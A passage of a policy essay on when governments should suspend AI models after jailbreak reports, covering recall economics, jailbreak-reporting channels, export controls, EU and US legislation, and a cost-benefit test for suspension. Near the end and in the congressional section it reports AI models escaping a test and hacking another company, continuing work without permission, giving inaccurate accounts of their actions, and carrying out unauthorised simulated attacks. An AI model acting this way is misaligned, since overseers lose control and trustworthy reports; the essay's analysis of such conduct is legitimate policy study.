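A recall also takes engineers away from building new products. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) studied this effect in medical-device companies in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*. They used data on every US device approval from 2003 to 2015, and on the recalls in which a device could harm patients, to measure how long each company took to bring out its next device. They analysed minor improvements separately from major new products, which normally need clinical trials.

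A company's own recall delayed its next device of either kind, mainly in the product area where the recall occurred. A later version of the study, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, estimates that a single recall causes a delay of up to 43 days, which costs the company more than $10 million in revenue. The delay can be far longer. Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005 after some patients died, and it did not submit its next new model to the FDA for six years.

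A 43-day delay is short for a medical device but long for an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, in September, so a delay of that length would have taken up roughly half the time between them. The delay may be worthwhile if engineers spend it on better safeguards, but if they spend it blocking a trivial bypass so that the model can go back on sale, the public waits longer for a product that is hardly any safer.

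### When a report may shut the product down

Suppose a small security company uses a model every day to repair its clients' software and discovers a narrow jailbreak. Under a rule that withdraws a model for any flaw, the company would lose its own tool by reporting the jailbreak, so it has a good reason to keep quiet. FAR.AI, whose chief executive Adam Gleave co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, tests models before release for many leading developers. A professional testing organisation like this depends on developers for access, and a developer might not invite it back after its report took a model offline.

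The same rule would make other people more eager to report. Someone who can remove a popular model from the market with one prompt could demand money for silence, or bet against the shares of companies that depend on the model, as Muddy Waters did with the maker of the flawed pacemakers.

Under a lax rule, developers can ignore testers. Software researchers can threaten to publish a flaw after a deadline, and some evidence suggests that pressure from legislators also makes software companies patch faster. People who find jailbreaks often have neither kind of leverage. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. A person who jailbreaks a Google model can click a thumbs-down button under the answer, but has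 nowhere to describe the method and gets no acknowledgement.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties to testers who report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But testers must be accepted into a company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is unclear whether a tester may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

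A working jailbreak for biological weapons shouldn't appear on social media before the developer has fixed it, which justifies an embargo until then but not permanent silence. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, wonders why anyone would sign a secrecy agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Testers who refuse to sign may publish on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

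Even a willing tester may not know where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems let the reporter remain anonymous. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so a person who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinating bodies. This saves the tester work, but developers can still choose not to act on the reports they receive.

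Legal risk discourages reporting too. A tester who tries to get dangerous answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. AI Frontiers notes that this may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes. The risk is greater with images of child sexual abuse. Possessing or sharing them can be an offence whatever the reason, so a tester who attaches them to a report as evidence may be breaking the law. Longpre and colleagues found guidance on this for only one of the 12 systems. A safe harbour would not protect the tester from prosecution, because a company can waive only its own claims.

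The Fable 5 order seems to have improved one of Anthropic's reporting channels. After the order, the company let the public report cyber jailbreaks of the model. It doesn't pay for these reports, but people can submit them without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company's channel for biological and other mass-casualty weapons remains closed to the public, although the danger there is at least as great. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that external pressure explains the difference. Their evidence comes from a single company, and both work in the field that would benefit from better-paid reporting, but the timing supports their conclusion.

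One proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them against a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and pay the finders. This would make it harder for a developer to suppress a report, and whether a product stays on the market would no longer depend on the tester's word alone. But developers would have to cooperate, which is unlikely if any report that reaches the government can lead to an order within a day.

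### Using a rule against a competitor

A company can gain when its competitor has to withdraw a product. Ball and colleagues found that medical-device companies brought out minor improvements sooner after a competitor's recall, even when the recalled device was only related to their own. After Guidant's recalls, its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new defibrillators in quick succession. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* found that competitors' shares rose briefly when a company announced a recall.

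A recall doesn't always help competitors. Jarrell and Peltzman found that other carmakers' shares fell too, which could happen if a recall makes buyers distrust the whole industry. Hoffer and colleagues found no significant effect on other carmakers' shares. AI customers can switch more easily than car owners because many applications can use another company's model after fairly small changes, so a developer whose model is suspended might lose business quickly.

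If the threshold for withdrawal is low, a company could deliberately get a rival's model withdrawn by finding a flaw in it. If any flaw were enough, the company would need only a narrow jailbreak, which should usually cost less to find than the universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's estimates. That cost would be trivial compared with the revenue a leading developer would lose in an outage as long as Fable 5's.

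If a company reports a flaw in a rival's model, the rival could retaliate, since the company's own model has flaws too. The two might get each other's products taken off the market, or they might tacitly agree not to report each other. Such an agreement would leave the public worse off than if neither had looked for flaws, because the people best able to find serious ones would be keeping them secret.

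A higher threshold for withdrawal that applies to every company removes most of a rival's opportunity to exploit the rules. A trivial finding would achieve nothing, while a serious one would deserve attention even if the reporter had selfish reasons for sending it. Testing each reported technique on comparable models, including the reporter's own, would further discourage selective complaints. One company's poor safeguards can lower the baseline for everyone, but the comparison would at least reveal when a competitor shared the flaw it was complaining about.

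It can be hard to infer a company's motive from its interests. Amazon reported the jailbreak and later helped Anthropic draft the severity scale. As an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, Amazon stood to lose money from a suspension. But it also develops its own AI models, which might gain customers if Anthropic's were unavailable.

These roles conflict, but nobody has published evidence that Amazon acted to harm Anthropic, and its large investment in Anthropic is a reason to doubt that it did. Amazon may simply have been worried about attacks on its customers, since Andy Jassy's warning covered every leading model. An official who receives a report from such a company doesn't need to determine its motive, because whether a jailbreak works doesn't depend on who found it. It is more useful to know the company's interests and have someone independent reproduce the finding.

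### Why officials may remove too much, or too little

The public blames officials more readily for a disaster than for a needless removal, which is hard to expose. If a government suspends a model and no attack follows, officials can say the suspension worked, and nobody can easily prove that there would have been no attack without it. People the suspension harmed, such as a programmer who fixed fewer bugs that month, may never connect their loss with it.

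Regulators often don't measure that loss either. Between 1972 and 1977, more American cars were recalled than built, yet McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that nobody knew whether the benefits of US vehicle recalls justified their cost. The regulator knew a great deal about the cost of its safety standards for new vehicles, but not about the cost of recalls. McDonald was a lawyer for Volkswagen, which had an interest in fewer recalls. But two decades earlier, the academics Marcus and Bromiley had also written that the agency did not routinely compare costs with benefits, and that it behaved as if it had to go ahead with recalls whatever they cost.

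Political pressure can also make regulators less willing to withdraw products. The Reagan administration decided that vehicle recalls had gone too far, and it cut the budget of the agency responsible for them by more than those of similar agencies. The FAA's reluctance to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash is probably another example. Airlines are few and well organised, and they can calculate what each day of a grounding costs them, while future passengers don't know which of them are in danger.

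The pressure officials face when they consider suspending an AI model depends partly on who uses it. Dozens of security experts spoke up for Fable 5, and Anthropic could send senior staff to Washington. A small developer with a few thousand customers could expect much less help. If its model had the same flaw, officials would face less opposition to suspending it and less pressure to let it return, even though the flaw would put fewer people at risk.

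## Who can order an AI model off the market, and on what evidence?

As of December 2026, the United States had no law written specifically to let federal officials take a dangerous AI model off the market. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June, it used a power meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreigners. The European Union has a power written for AI models, and members of Congress have proposed several. These powers differ mainly in who decides and how much they must prove before the model goes offline.

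### The export-control letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department mostly controls exports by publishing lists of items that need a licence, but its rules also let it tell a single company by letter that it needs one. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading model on national-security grounds.

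Lutnick didn't have to publish any finding. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets companies ask a court to overturn an unreasonable decision. A company can still argue that an export order breaches the Constitution or goes beyond the 2018 Act, but it is unlikely to win just by showing that the evidence was weak.

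That secrecy makes sense for machine parts, because explaining why a part is sensitive may reveal what American spies know about a foreign weapons programme. It made less sense for Fable 5, since Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

The order applied to people inside the United States because the deemed-export rule covers foreign nationals there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that the rule can also affect a developer's customers. If a Texas company's coding tool automatically sends requests to a restricted model, the company may have to find out whether any of its engineers are foreign nationals. The firm advises companies to check for tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

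Export law is also awkward to apply to a hosted model. Anthropic's users received only Fable 5's answers, never a copy of the model. If the order had lasted, a court might have had to decide whether providing those answers counts as an export.

A company can escape such an order by getting a licence or persuading the department to drop the requirement. The department ended the June directive on the 30th, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The department had set itself no deadline, and the same officials who imposed the order decided when Anthropic had done enough.

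### What the White House has added

President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. But a president can use an executive order only to direct how agencies use their existing powers, so Congress would have to create any new power to stop a private company from selling a model.

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main measures, including internal and external auditors, as voluntary. An auditor could tell a company that its model is unsafe, but if the company kept selling it, the government would have to use export controls or another general law to stop sales.

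### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 sets a clearer test for a mild measure than for a severe one. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the only stated condition is that the request be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation for those too, because it might have to defend its decision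 in court. It can demand access to the model for that evaluation.

Before the Commission orders a model off the market, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A provider can therefore avoid a withdrawal by agreeing to repair the model.

The provider also has procedural rights, which the Act borrows from EU product law. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

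The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it would use them.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once those rules start to apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can order the same steps, normally with a deadline of 15 working days or less. A jailbreak would matter under these rules if it showed that the system failed a legal requirement, such as one on cybersecurity.

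Britain has no equivalent of Article 93. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

### What California and New York can do

California requires developers of leading models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours. Neither law lets state officials halt a model.

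States can ask a judge to halt an AI model. thezvi mentions in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. In a lawsuit, the company sees the evidence and can answer it, but the states have to fit their worries about AI into laws written for other purposes.

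### The proposals in Congress

The main American proposals would give the decision to different people:

| Proposal | What would justify an order | Who would decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain emergencies, including a loss of control over the model | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House in July 2026; one sponsor is rewriting it |
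| Senate negotiators' draft | The government judges the model unsafe | The government, though the company could go to court | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A private draft shared with members of Congress |
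| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | It contains no power to halt a model | Nobody | A policy paper from November 2026 |

The **AI Kill Switch Act** would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their models down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a shutdown mechanism could pay up to $2 million a day, and a company that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Ignoring an order for 18 days, the length of Fable 5's outage, could cost up to $360 million.

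The cybersecurity agency CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so one department would both define the emergencies and declare them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a shutdown power that applies when AI systems "cause certain catastrophic incidents". If so, even a very dangerous jailbreak found by a friendly tester would not justify an order until someone had used it to cause such an incident.

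Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** on 23 July with four other members, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. Under the bill, Lutnick could have made the same decision about Fable 5, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which export law did not require him to do.

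The bill comes from a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the draft would give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year and put it in charge of a system of independent auditors. The FRONTIER Act also provides for independent audits, so the Secretary could have evidence beyond a phone call from a rival company.

By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

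Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. An earlier Punchbowl report, summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, attributed a delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

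**The AEGIS Act**, drafted by Anthropic, became public in October, when Politico reported on it. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine each developer and its models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kind in the table would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

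According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, wrote in a public reply to critics that the draft does not replace the government's national-security powers or its export controls. If he is right, the Commerce Department could avoid the judge and repeat what happened in June by sending another letter like Lutnick's.

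The November framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, names no author. It would give examiners full access to models and facilities, but no power to stop the use of a model they concluded was too dangerous. Agencies would have six months to publish the framework's hazard levels, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

Other proposals would affect whole classes of models or the people who test them. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up an agency to oversee it, which would stop models whether or not anyone had found a flaw in them. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would, among other things, prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Unless it has an exception for research, the ban could make it illegal for testers like FAR.AI to build the programs they use to find jailbreaks.

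### Are the thresholds in Anthropic's draft too high?

Critics attacked the AEGIS draft over how much harm and how much proof it required. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion exclude some very serious harm. A jailbreak that was likely to help criminals shut down a few hospitals, killing 20 patients and costing $300 million, would not qualify. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This suggests that the department could seldom point to past harm on the required scale. It doesn't prove that the threshold is too high, because a judge would also have to consider possible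 future harm.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the figures from existing California law. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them and said they would not limit companies' liability or the government's other powers.

The California precedent is weaker support than it seems. California's law uses the figures to define catastrophic risks, and requires developers to explain how they assess and manage those risks. Anthropic's draft uses the figures to limit when a court can halt a model. Setting the threshold too high could do more harm under the draft, where people may die while a model stays online, than under California's law, where the public misses some information. On the other hand, taking a product away from its users needs a better reason than asking its maker for a document. Anthropic could defend a high threshold on that ground, but it would have to make that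 argument rather than rely on California's choice.

thezvi objects that the Hugging Face attack would have triggered nothing under these thresholds, although any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have had to report it. On reporting, the criticism seems out of date, because Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. It still applies to halting. A judge could not halt a model just because it had broken into another company, unless the department also showed an imminent risk of much greater harm.

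The reported wording is vague about how likely the harm must be. A risk can be "foreseeable" whether its probability is 1% or 90%, and "imminent" describes how soon the harm might come more than how likely it is. A judge could therefore read the wording as allowing a halt over a small chance of a catastrophe, or as requiring proof that one was nearly certain. Cimino acknowledges the complaint that the draft puts too heavy a burden of proof on the Commerce Department. He answers that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power.

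### Should the order come before the hearing?

Anthropic objected in June to an order based on verbal evidence. Its draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before taking a model offline. thezvi disagrees and wants officials to take the model down first and argue afterwards, because a mistake with a very capable model may be impossible to undo.

thezvi calls the government's handling of Fable 5 ad hoc and says it damaged both relations with allies and confidence in American technology. He wants a formal procedure that a developer could quickly challenge in court. Anthropic also wants a judge involved, but the two disagree about whether the model should keep running until the judge has decided.

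An example with invented figures shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a hearing takes three days, and each day offline costs customers and the developer $10 million. A needless order then costs $30 million. Suppose also that a truly dangerous flaw would cause $1 billion of damage if the model stayed online for those three days. If *p* is the probability that the flaw is that dangerous, acting first is cheaper on average when

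*p* × $1,000 million > (1 − *p*) × $30 million

which is true whenever *p* is above about 3%. Officials could justify a three-day suspension on quite thin evidence. If the model stayed offline for 18 days, as Fable 5 did, a needless order would cost $180 million and the necessary probability would rise to about 15%. The longer an order can last before anyone reviews it, the more evidence officials should need to issue it.

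Cimino compares Anthropic's proposal with American workplace law, which lets the government ask a federal court to stop an imminently dangerous activity. thezvi points out that the judge can grant a temporary order without notifying the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Act limits such an order to five days, so a court can act quickly without leaving a company shut down indefinitely.

thezvi doesn't find the comparison reassuring, because workplace and chemical dangers are usually limited in scale, while a loss of control over AI might be permanent. But that is an argument about how much evidence a judge should require and how quickly the judge should act. It does not show that officials should decide alone, provided a judge is available at any hour.

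Officials may have good reasons not to publish their evidence, since a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers copy it, and an intelligence report might expose its source. Neither reason normally justifies keeping the evidence from the developer, which needs to know about the flaw to repair it. There might be an exception if officials suspected someone inside the company. Otherwise, they could give their written reasons to the developer and a judge in private and publish a shorter version after the repair.

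Requiring written reasons also discourages officials from abusing the power. An official who can shut down a company's main product may be able to win concessions on something unrelated by threatening an order over the phone, without issuing one. Such threats are easier to make when officials never have to write down what is wrong with the product. thezvi takes this danger seriously, even though he wants officials to be able to act fast.

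### Where would the evidence come from?

A judge or cabinet secretary needs more than a developer's advertising to tell whether a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the evidence would come largely from independent evaluators. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on their conclusions. But an evaluator that often reported dangers might still lose business to a more lenient one. Cimino says Anthropic is looking for ways to prevent this "evaluator shopping". thezvi points out that the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. He gives this as another reason for letting officials take a model down first.

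The 72-hour deadline may not bring a quick warning either, because the 72 hours start only when the evaluator finishes the assessment. An evaluator who noticed something alarming on the first day of a two-month assessment might not have to tell anyone until it was over.

Federal examiners inside the companies, as in the November framework, would depend less on the developer's goodwill. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for embedded evaluators, who could work for the government or for private organisations it licenses. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* quotes Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, objecting that the measurements needed to block models above a certain capability are still being developed. He argues that nobody can enforce such a block until those measurements exist.

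The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposed federal framework because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a serious obstacle to automatic rules but less of one to emergency orders, because a tester can demonstrate that a particular jailbreak produces a working attack without a scale for every model. A judge would still need to know how much the attack added to what criminals could already do, and the draft scales for measuring that are new and cover only cybersecurity.

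### Could any of these bills pass?

AP found no clear consensus in early December on which core ideas could become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto.

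Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry, so a veto is a real possibility. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could attract enough support in both parties to override it. Cruz, one of the Senate negotiators, said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

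Legislators may agree more easily that a model must have an off switch than on who may use the switch. If they passed only the off-switch requirement, developers would be better prepared to obey a shutdown order, but the government would still have to rely on laws such as the export rules for the authority to issue one. Lutnick's successors could then suspend a model for the same unpublished reasons, and the developer would be less able to claim that it couldn't comply selectively or in time.

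## What test for suspension would avoid both reckless launches and paralysis?

A judge or cabinet secretary with the power to take a model offline needs a test for when to use it. If the test is too lax, developers can launch carelessly and count on repairing the damage afterwards, but if it is too strict, minor findings will keep useful models off the market. The most defensible test compares the harm that would remain after an interim mitigation with the benefit that users would lose in a suspension. Other tests are weaker grounds for suspension, but some help officials decide when to make that comparison and how fast to act.

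### Five candidate tests

The simplest test is to suspend a model for any demonstrated flaw. Officials wouldn't have to judge how serious the flaw was, which would matter most if a single safeguard kept the public from getting a weapon design from the model and there was no time to find out how badly that safeguard had failed. But since every capable model seems to have flaws, most of the models officials suspended would be acceptable ones.

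Officials could instead measure how much the flaw adds to what an attacker can already do, and suspend the model only if the gain exceeds a set level. This works well when a bypass yields something that anyone can get from another model, as Anthropic says of Amazon's finding. It fails when every developer's model has the same dangerous flaw, because no model adds anything to what the others supply, and all of them stay on sale. The test also ignores how quickly the developer can fix the flaw. Even one that helps attackers a great deal may not justify a suspension if the developer can block it within the hour.

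A test for suspension should include whether an interim mitigation can control the risk. US agencies did roughly this in January 2024, when they kept their Ivanti devices in use under a temporary fix, then disconnected them once attackers had found ways around it. The FDA's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risk is similar. The worst failure is a mitigation that only seems to work. A filter like Anthropic's new classifier may block the reported technique but miss one that a criminal is keeping secret.

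The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would reserve emergency action for an imminent catastrophe. That requirement gives companies good protection against an official who wants to punish them and cannot point to an approaching disaster, but it does little to protect the public from dangers that arrive at a low, steady rate. FAA staff estimated that an uncorrected 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes, but over decades, so none looked imminent.

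The last candidate test is whether the flaw undermines the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Anthropic argued that Fable 5's risks would be comparable to those of models already on sale, because jailbreaks would be narrow or very expensive and monitoring would catch those that worked. A universal jailbreak that cost $50 to find would refute part of that case. Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic had told everyone to expect, so the finding left the case intact.

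Suspending a model when a finding refutes such an assumption lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but it also rewards developers for being vague. Anthropic predicted at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so it could claim that finding one refuted none of its assumptions. A developer that made precise promises could lose its model because a filter it had rated at 99.5% stopped only 98% of attacks. A refuted assumption is a good reason to reopen the release decision, but not to suspend the model automatically.

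### Weighing harm against benefit

Whether a risk is under control depends on how much risk is acceptable, and that depends partly on what people would lose without the model. The comparison can be written as a formula. Suspend when

*p* × *H* × (1 − *m*) > *B*

- *p* is the extra chance, per day, of a serious attack if the model stays available with the flaw.
- *H* is the damage that such an attack would do, in dollars.
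- *m* is the share of the expected harm that an interim mitigation stops, from 0 to 1.
- *B* is the net benefit, in dollars, that people would lose for each day of suspension.

The word "extra" excludes attacks that would happen anyway, for instance because the criminal can use another model. *B* likewise excludes whatever customers can still get from a substitute. *B* includes attacks that defenders would have prevented with the model, which was the main harm security experts saw in the Fable 5 order.

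With invented figures, and a benefit of $1 million a day, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of an attack per day | Damage | Share stopped by a filter | Remaining harm per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $1 billion | None | $100,000 | Keep the model available |
| 0.001 | $10 billion | None | $10 million | Suspend it |
| 0.001 | $10 billion | 90% | $1 million | Break-even |

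The expected harm from one of the first two flaws is a hundred times that from the other, though both might look equally alarming in a news report. The filter in the third row changes the answer even though it doesn't repair the flaw.

A filter also blocks some harmless requests. If that costs users $200,000 a day, keeping the filtered model available is worth only $800,000 a day, which is less than the $1 million of remaining harm, so suspension is the better choice. A filter that stopped 95% of the harm at the same cost would leave $500,000 of harm a day, and the model could stay available.

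Limiting access may do better than either full suspension or unrestricted access. Suppose that vetted customers account for 60% of the benefit and 1% of the expected harm. Cutting off everyone else would preserve $600,000 in benefit and leave $100,000 in harm each day, a daily gain of $500,000 over full suspension. Google made a similar choice before launch when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being and gave only limited access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

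Officials also need to add up the expected harm from all the flaws that a developer has not yet fixed. Ten flaws that each add $200,000 a day in expected harm would all pass if officials considered them one by one. Together they add $2 million a day, twice the benefit in the example.

### When nobody knows the probability

No one can say whether the daily chance of an attack is 0.0001 or 0.001. It is often easier to calculate how high the chance would have to be and then ask whether the real one is likely to be higher. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even chance:

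*B* / (*H* × (1 − *m*))

If a release brings $1 million a day in benefits and an attack could do $10 billion in damage, the break-even chance of an attack without a filter is 0.0001 a day, or about one attack every 27 years. A filter that stops 90% of the harm raises the break-even chance to about one attack every 2.7 years. People who disagree about the exact probability of an attack may still agree that it is well above or below the break-even figure.

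If they cannot agree, the average of their estimates matters more than the most popular one. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a jailbreak is nearly harmless, with a daily attack probability of 0.00001, and a 10% chance that it is very dangerous, with a probability of 0.005. The average is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.000509

With possible damage of $10 billion, the expected harm is about $5.1 million a day, even though the most likely estimate alone would give only $100,000. The less likely estimate accounts for almost all of that harm, so a suspension is justified, but only until testers find out which estimate is right. If that takes three days, the suspension costs $3 million and avoids about $15 million in expected harm. Nine times out of ten, the model then goes back into service. The case for a short suspension with testing is therefore much stronger than the case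 for an open-ended one.

The same arithmetic can be abused. If someone imagines $100 trillion in damage, a daily probability of only one in ten million produces $10 million of expected harm. Nobody can disprove a probability that small, so this would in effect restore the any-flaw rule. Officials should therefore have to tie their estimate to something a tester has demonstrated about the specific flaw, such as a working attack or a jailbreak that unlocks a whole class of requests.

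Irreversible harm also complicates the calculation, because compensating a hospital after an attack does not help the patients who died. One response is to give such harm extra weight. In the first row of the table, an official would have to multiply it by more than ten before the $100,000 outweighed the $1 million. Another response is to cap the daily chance of mass deaths, whatever the benefit. Either choice is a moral judgment that legislators should make in advance, because an official under pressure could choose whatever weight produced the desired answer.

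Suspensions can do irreversible harm too. If a hospital's programmers lose the model they were using to repair its systems, and criminals break in that week and patients die as a result, restoring the model later won't undo those deaths. An official who gives extra weight to deaths from misuse should give the same weight to deaths from a suspension.

### Should it be harder to remove a model than to withhold it?

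A simple argument for using the same bar for suspension as for launch is that a flaw dangerous enough to stop a launch is no less dangerous once the product has been released.

The case for a higher bar for removal than for release is that people come to rely on a product. A company that has built its customer service around a model loses more when the model is withdrawn than if it had never had the model. The formula already includes this loss in *B*, so officials can apply the same rule to a release and a removal and still reach different answers.

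GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a launch that could be stopped with little disruption. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release in late September, after internal tests in which the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. GPT-6.1 was also less inclined to give up when a task became hard, which is an improvement but also a risk in a model that doesn't reliably stop at the limits of its permission.

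Nobody depended on GPT-6.1 when OpenAI cancelled it, and customers still had the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore lost only about seven weeks of whatever improvement GPT-6.1 would have offered over GPT-6.

OpenAI held back the version after GPT-6 Astra but did not withdraw Astra itself, which may mean it has a lower bar for products already on sale. Astra was its first model at what the company calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute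 found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

That pattern fits two bars, but it also fits a single bar that GPT-6 cleared and GPT-6.1 did not, since the newer model did worse on deception. Outsiders can't tell from the company's statements which explanation is right. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as speaking of "an extremely high bar", but nobody can check a model against that phrase.

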